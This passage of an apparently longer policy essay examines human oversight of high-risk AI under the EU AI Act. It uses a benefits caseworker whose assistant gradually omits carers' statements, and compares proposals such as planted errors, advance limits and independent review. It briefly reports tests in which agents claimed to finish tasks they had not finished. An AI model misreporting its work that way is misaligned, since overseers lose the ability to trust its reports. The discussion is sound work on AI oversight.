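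The Act probably works best when its assumptions about oversight hold, as when a trained recruiter has the applications in front of her, time to read them and no part in producing the ranking. It works worst when the overseer has spent a year adapting to the system. For biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match separately. For every other high-risk system, Article 26 requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't require independence, so an employer may appoint someone whose judgement the system has helped to form.

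## What could make oversight work when the overseer is part of the process?

Suppose a caseworker decides claims for a disability allowance. Her AI assistant summarises each claimant's file, drafts the decision letter and learns which evidence she quotes. She mostly quotes doctors' reports, because they are short and easy to cite. The assistant therefore puts them at the top of its summaries and gives steadily less space to statements from relatives and carers. After a year she rarely opens the full file, and she has come to think of carers' statements as weak evidence. As a result, some claimants who seldom see a doctor are losing money they are entitled to.

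The AI Act classifies using AI to assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, so the office will probably have to assign an overseer, and it may well choose her. Researchers have proposed several ways to make this arrangement work or to avoid it. The proposals differ in what the provider, the employer and the user would have to do, and most of the papers report no trials with people.

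### Support for the overseer's thinking

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to design for the overseer's attention as seriously as for an agent's abilities. They list more than twenty measures, some of which deliberately slow the overseer down. The caseworker might have to record a provisional decision before she sees the draft, or choose each time whether to see it. Before a refusal, the software might require her to state what evidence would change her mind or to confirm a particular fact.

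People tend to agree with a recommendation they see before forming their own view, which is the reason for recording a decision first. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on this tendency, and it fits the writers who read an assistant's suggestion before they had finished thinking. But the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study usually preferred the AI's paragraph even after writing their own. Committing first may therefore be less useful for protecting the caseworker's judgement than for recording it, so that someone could later compare it with her decisions. Mitchell and colleagues also concede that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, which gives providers a reason to leave these pauses out.

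Other measures help an overseer catch up on what the system has been doing. The software can group related actions and show all the changes together, so she reviews one finished piece of work instead of approving twenty small steps. It can also check dates and sums and leave her the questions that need judgement. For the caseworker, the most useful display might be a list of the documents in the file that are missing from the summary.

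The employer would be responsible for breaks, shifts and rotation, including between assisted and unassisted versions of the same job. Bainbridge's point that attention fades quickly supports the breaks. Regular practice without AI is meant to preserve the skill that oversight requires. But the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study still examined some patients without AI, so if AI did weaken their skill, occasional unaided work may not be enough to protect it.

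An employer can also plant known errors in the assistant's output and count how many the overseer catches. If she misses too many, she gets a break, a different task or more training. This measures oversight directly, but a precise estimate takes many planted errors. A caseworker who catches 8 out of 10 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. The office would also need a reliable way to remove the planted errors she missed before any letters went out.

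Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier studies to support most of these measures but report no trial of their own. They recommend combining several, partly because breaks, rotation and planted errors still work when the overseer's judgement has weakened. An on-screen question can fail then, because she can answer it as carelessly as she approves the draft.

### Does it help to know how the assistant works?

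Article 14 expects overseers to understand what a system can and cannot do, so training seems an obvious remedy. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested one form of training with 48 people who had little experience of AI writing assistants. Each participant wrote a cover letter with an assistant that suggested sentences on request. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the suggestions. Before writing, one group watched a video about how to use the assistant. The other group's video also explained how the assistant generated its suggestions.

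The second group understood the assistant better, but their letters contained more errors per word, by 0.67 standard deviations, and they accepted more faulty suggestions per word. The researchers had expected them to write better letters. The two groups' letters were about equally good in relevance, flow and tone. Both groups requested, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates and felt strongly in control.

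Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much. People in the second group did rate it easier to use, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing several measures. They may also have paid more attention to the content of the suggestions than to their spelling. Their video was also more than twice as long, which may have left them less patient.

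The result needs replicating, especially because a pilot with eight people had suggested the opposite. In the pilot, 11 per cent of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked contained errors, compared with 22 per cent for the others. A misspelt cover letter is also much less serious than a wrongly refused benefit. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat a lesson on language models as preparation for oversight. The caseworker needs to know that *her* assistant neglects carers' statements, which a general explanation would not tell her.

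### Setting limits in advance

Baum and colleagues start from the problem that nobody can check an agent's every action without losing the time it was supposed to save. They propose adding "anticipatory" oversight, in which the person who delegates a task sets the agent's limits and conditions before it acts. She writes them down in what they call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. For the benefits assistant, it might include the following:

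- *Purposes.* Draft correct decisions first and quick ones second.
- *Boundaries.* Never draft a refusal from an incomplete file.
- *Considerations.* Give carers' statements more weight when there is little medical evidence.
- *Triggers for handing over.* Stop and ask a person when two pieces of evidence conflict.

The agent then works within the agenda. Afterwards the person reviews many cases at once, looks for patterns she would object to, and revises the agenda for the next round. She still intervenes while the agent is working, but mainly when one of the triggers occurs.

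For this to work, the system must be able to represent reasons that other reasons can outweigh, as well as fixed rules. Its records must be readable enough for a person to compare them with the agenda. Revisions must also take effect quickly, without retraining the whole model.

Baum and colleagues map these requirements onto Article 14. Readable records help overseers understand the system and monitor it for anomalies, and an agenda expressed as reasons helps them interpret its output. The ability to revise the agenda and safeguards that can halt the agent support the overseers' power to override and stop it. Anticipatory oversight is therefore compatible with much of the article, but the mapping omits the provision on automation bias, which matters most for the caseworker.

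Providers would have to build a system that can follow an agenda, and writing the agenda would probably be the deployer's job under Article 26. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing one might modify the system so much that the law treats the deployer as its provider.

Who answers for a failure depends on where it happened. The person who delegated the task must answer if the agenda left out something important or nobody read the records. The provider must answer if the system could not represent the agenda or did not follow it. Both can be fully answerable for the same harm, though who should pay compensation is a separate question. The account covers one person supervising her own agents and explicitly excludes cases in which an institution delegates the work. At a benefits office, for example, managers, lawyers and caseworkers would all influence the agenda, so the account doesn't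 settle who would answer for it.

The proposal is philosophical, and Baum and colleagues report no trial. They acknowledge that an office could write agendas and file inspection reports without controlling anything. They also doubt that present agents meet the three requirements, and cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. They conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and cannot support it, organisations should wait before using them.

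When a person and a system adapt to each other, an agenda can also serve as a record of the person's earlier views. If the caseworker wrote hers before she started using the assistant, it shows what she thought of carers' statements then. But she is also supposed to revise it. If she has come to think such statements are weak, she may delete the line about them and consider that an improvement, so somebody else should probably compare the versions.

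### Giving the review to someone else

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The framework separates the task layer, where people and AI do the work, from the oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. Oversight can itself have three layers. Real-time oversight corrects individual outputs, systemic oversight looks for patterns and changes the system or the way people use it, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. For example, the caseworker might correct a letter, while a quality team compares hundreds of decisions and a compliance officer checks that the office follows the law.

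These layers describe roles, and one person may hold several. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system and also overrides its mistakes. So the framework doesn't require a separate reviewer, but it identifies the jobs the office could give to one. Mitchell and colleagues make a more direct case for one, saying that an overseer should not benefit from approving the output. If the office judges the caseworker by how many claims she closes, she benefits from every draft she accepts. A reviewer who has no such target and has not spent a year with the assistant has less reason to approve a bad draft and a better chance of noticing what is missing.

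This independence leaves the reviewer with less context than the caseworker. The caseworker may have spoken to the claimant on the phone and know why a doctor's letter has an odd date, while the reviewer has only the file. She may overturn a good decision because she doesn't understand it, or defer to the caseworker because she suspects she is missing something. Gaube and colleagues' conditions for successful oversight include having the right information, interpreting it correctly and being able to intervene with reasonable effort. An outsider can fail on any of these. A log of the caseworker's reasons would help, but the reviewer should read the original file first, because relying on the assistant's summary would lead her to miss the same things the caseworker did.

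Suppose the missing statements make 2 decisions in 100 wrong, and a full file takes 40 minutes to read. If the reviewer spends 33 hours checking 50 decisions at random, her chance of reading at least one wrong decision is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, she would have to read about 150 files, which takes 100 hours. Even then, a single wrong decision may look like an ordinary slip. She would do better to concentrate on refusals with little medical evidence, but she would first have to suspect that the problem was there.

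A second person can also make the first less careful. Gaube and colleagues tried out a template for describing oversight arrangements in four fields: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they used it to identify a risk that two official overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. This suggests that the template can expose weaknesses on paper. They define effective oversight as oversight that reduces harm, but they did not measure whether using the template does so.

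### Regulating the pair

A third group of proposals applies to the person and the AI together. Gutoreva and colleagues, who regard AI as part of the self, want the two to regulate each other. Across their paper, they propose that a system should justify its answers, signal uncertainty, show where information came from and let users compare sources. It should also prompt users to verify an answer when the stakes are high, and help them see what it is focusing on.

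In the benefits office, the assistant might link each sentence of its summary to a document and prompt the caseworker to open the file before refusing a claim. These features would be just as sensible in an ordinary tool, but this approach would also test how the caseworker and assistant perform together. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring how far people's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions under comparable conditions. They also cite a distinction between how often people rely on AI and whether they do so in the right cases. If 10 of 100 drafts are wrong and the caseworker rejects 10, her rejection rate looks perfect because it matches the error rate. But if she picks them at random, she will catch only one bad draft on average.

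Calvano and colleagues derived four broader principles for symbiotic AI from their literature review:

- *Transparency* means that the system can explain its outputs and that people can understand them.
- *Fairness* covers accurate information and protection from unjustified discrimination.
- *Automation level* is the balance between automation and human control, whether people supervise the system or take part in its decisions.
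- *Protection* covers privacy, safety and security.

Fairness matters particularly to the claimants, because the assistant's habit hurts people who seldom see a doctor. A provider or employer that compared refusal rates between groups might notice this before any caseworker did. But none of the principles' nine listed dimensions covers whether users keep their ability to judge, so an assistant could satisfy all nine while the caseworker forgot how to assess a file.

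The five-part assessment method that Carnevale and colleagues are developing at Bari comes closer to addressing that problem. Developers first describe the AI model, including its users and any other AI systems it depends on. They then describe the symbiosis: whether it involves the body, which tasks the person and system share, and how autonomous the system is. The third part covers the data used in training and in operation. The fourth, proportionality, covers whether the purpose justifies the risks and whether a less intrusive method would do. The fifth, governance, covers who is responsible for what and how the people the system affects are involved.

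The description of the symbiosis is the most distinctive part, because it treats the relationship itself as something to assess. If developers complete it only before launch, they will describe the assistant as it was on the first day, but the caseworker's trouble took months to develop. Carnevale and colleagues leave the detailed screening questions out of their article and describe the method as unfinished. They report no trial of it, and neither Gutoreva and colleagues nor Calvano and colleagues report a trial of their principles.

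A serious objection to regulating the pair is that it could mean monitoring the person. To find out whether the caseworker still thinks independently, someone has to record what she decides, how long she takes and how often she disagrees with the assistant. Mitchell and colleagues propose such measures and admit that they are a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could reuse to judge her performance. The measures can also stop working once people know about them. A caseworker can leave a file open without reading it if her employer tracks reading time, or reject a few harmless drafts if it counts disagreements.

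This objection is strongest against tracking individuals all the time. An office can learn a lot by examining the assistant's summaries, without collecting data on how quickly anyone reads. It could also report the results of planted errors for a whole team and promise not to use them for discipline. But neither method would show whether a particular caseworker's standards had changed, and the office would have to accept not knowing that to protect her privacy.

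### What each would catch at the benefits office

The proposals place quite different demands on the three parties.

| Proposal | Provider | Employer | User | Trial with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for thinking | Builds in pauses and clearer displays | Arranges breaks, rotation and practice, and plants errors | Forms a view first and sometimes works unaided | Authors cite earlier studies but report no trial of their own |
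| Explaining how the system works | Writes the explanation | Gives people time to learn it | Learns it | 48 people, who made more errors after the fuller explanation |
| Limits in advance | Makes the system follow the limits and keep readable records | Decides who writes, inspects and revises them | Handles the cases the system passes on | None reported |
| Separate review | Supplies the necessary records | Appoints a reviewer with time and authority | Explains her decisions | None reported, though the authors tried the template in four fields |
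| Co-regulation | Shows sources and uncertainty | Allows time for checking | Compares and verifies | None reported |
| Four principles | Designs for all four | Chooses how much control people keep | Little that is specific | None reported |
| Bari assessment | Describes the system and the relationship | Helps define responsibilities | Takes part in consultation | None reported |

They would also catch different failures.

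| Failure | Most likely to catch it | Likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| One letter gives the wrong income | Automatic checks, or links to the source documents | An assessment done before launch |
| Summaries gradually drop carers' statements | Inspecting many cases against limits set in advance | Approving letters one at a time |
| People who seldom see a doctor lose more claims | Comparing refusals between groups, under the fairness principle | Explaining how the model works |
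| The caseworker now undervalues carers' statements | A separate reviewer who reads the original files | The caseworker's own provisional decision |
| She can no longer assess a file unaided | Regular work without AI | The four principles |
| She approves drafts unread when she is tired | Planted errors, with breaks to prevent it | Limits set in advance |
| Nobody has the job of checking what the assistant learns | The governance part of the Bari assessment | Better displays |

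These predictions are based on how each proposal works, since none of the authors tried theirs on benefit decisions. The change in the caseworker's standard is probably the hardest failure to catch, because many of the measures rely on her judgement. A small office that could adopt only a few measures might start with the list of omitted documents and a colleague from another team who reads some of the refusals. The list takes the caseworker a few seconds per claim, and the colleague can look for the pattern that the caseworker no longer sees.

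Claimants can catch some mistakes too. Baum and colleagues point out that, besides readable records, the people affected need a recognised right to challenge a decision and the resources to use it. If each letter listed the evidence the office had considered, a claimant could see that her sister's statement was missing and appeal. But someone who is ill and short of money may not appeal, so a low number of appeals would not prove that the office's decisions were right.
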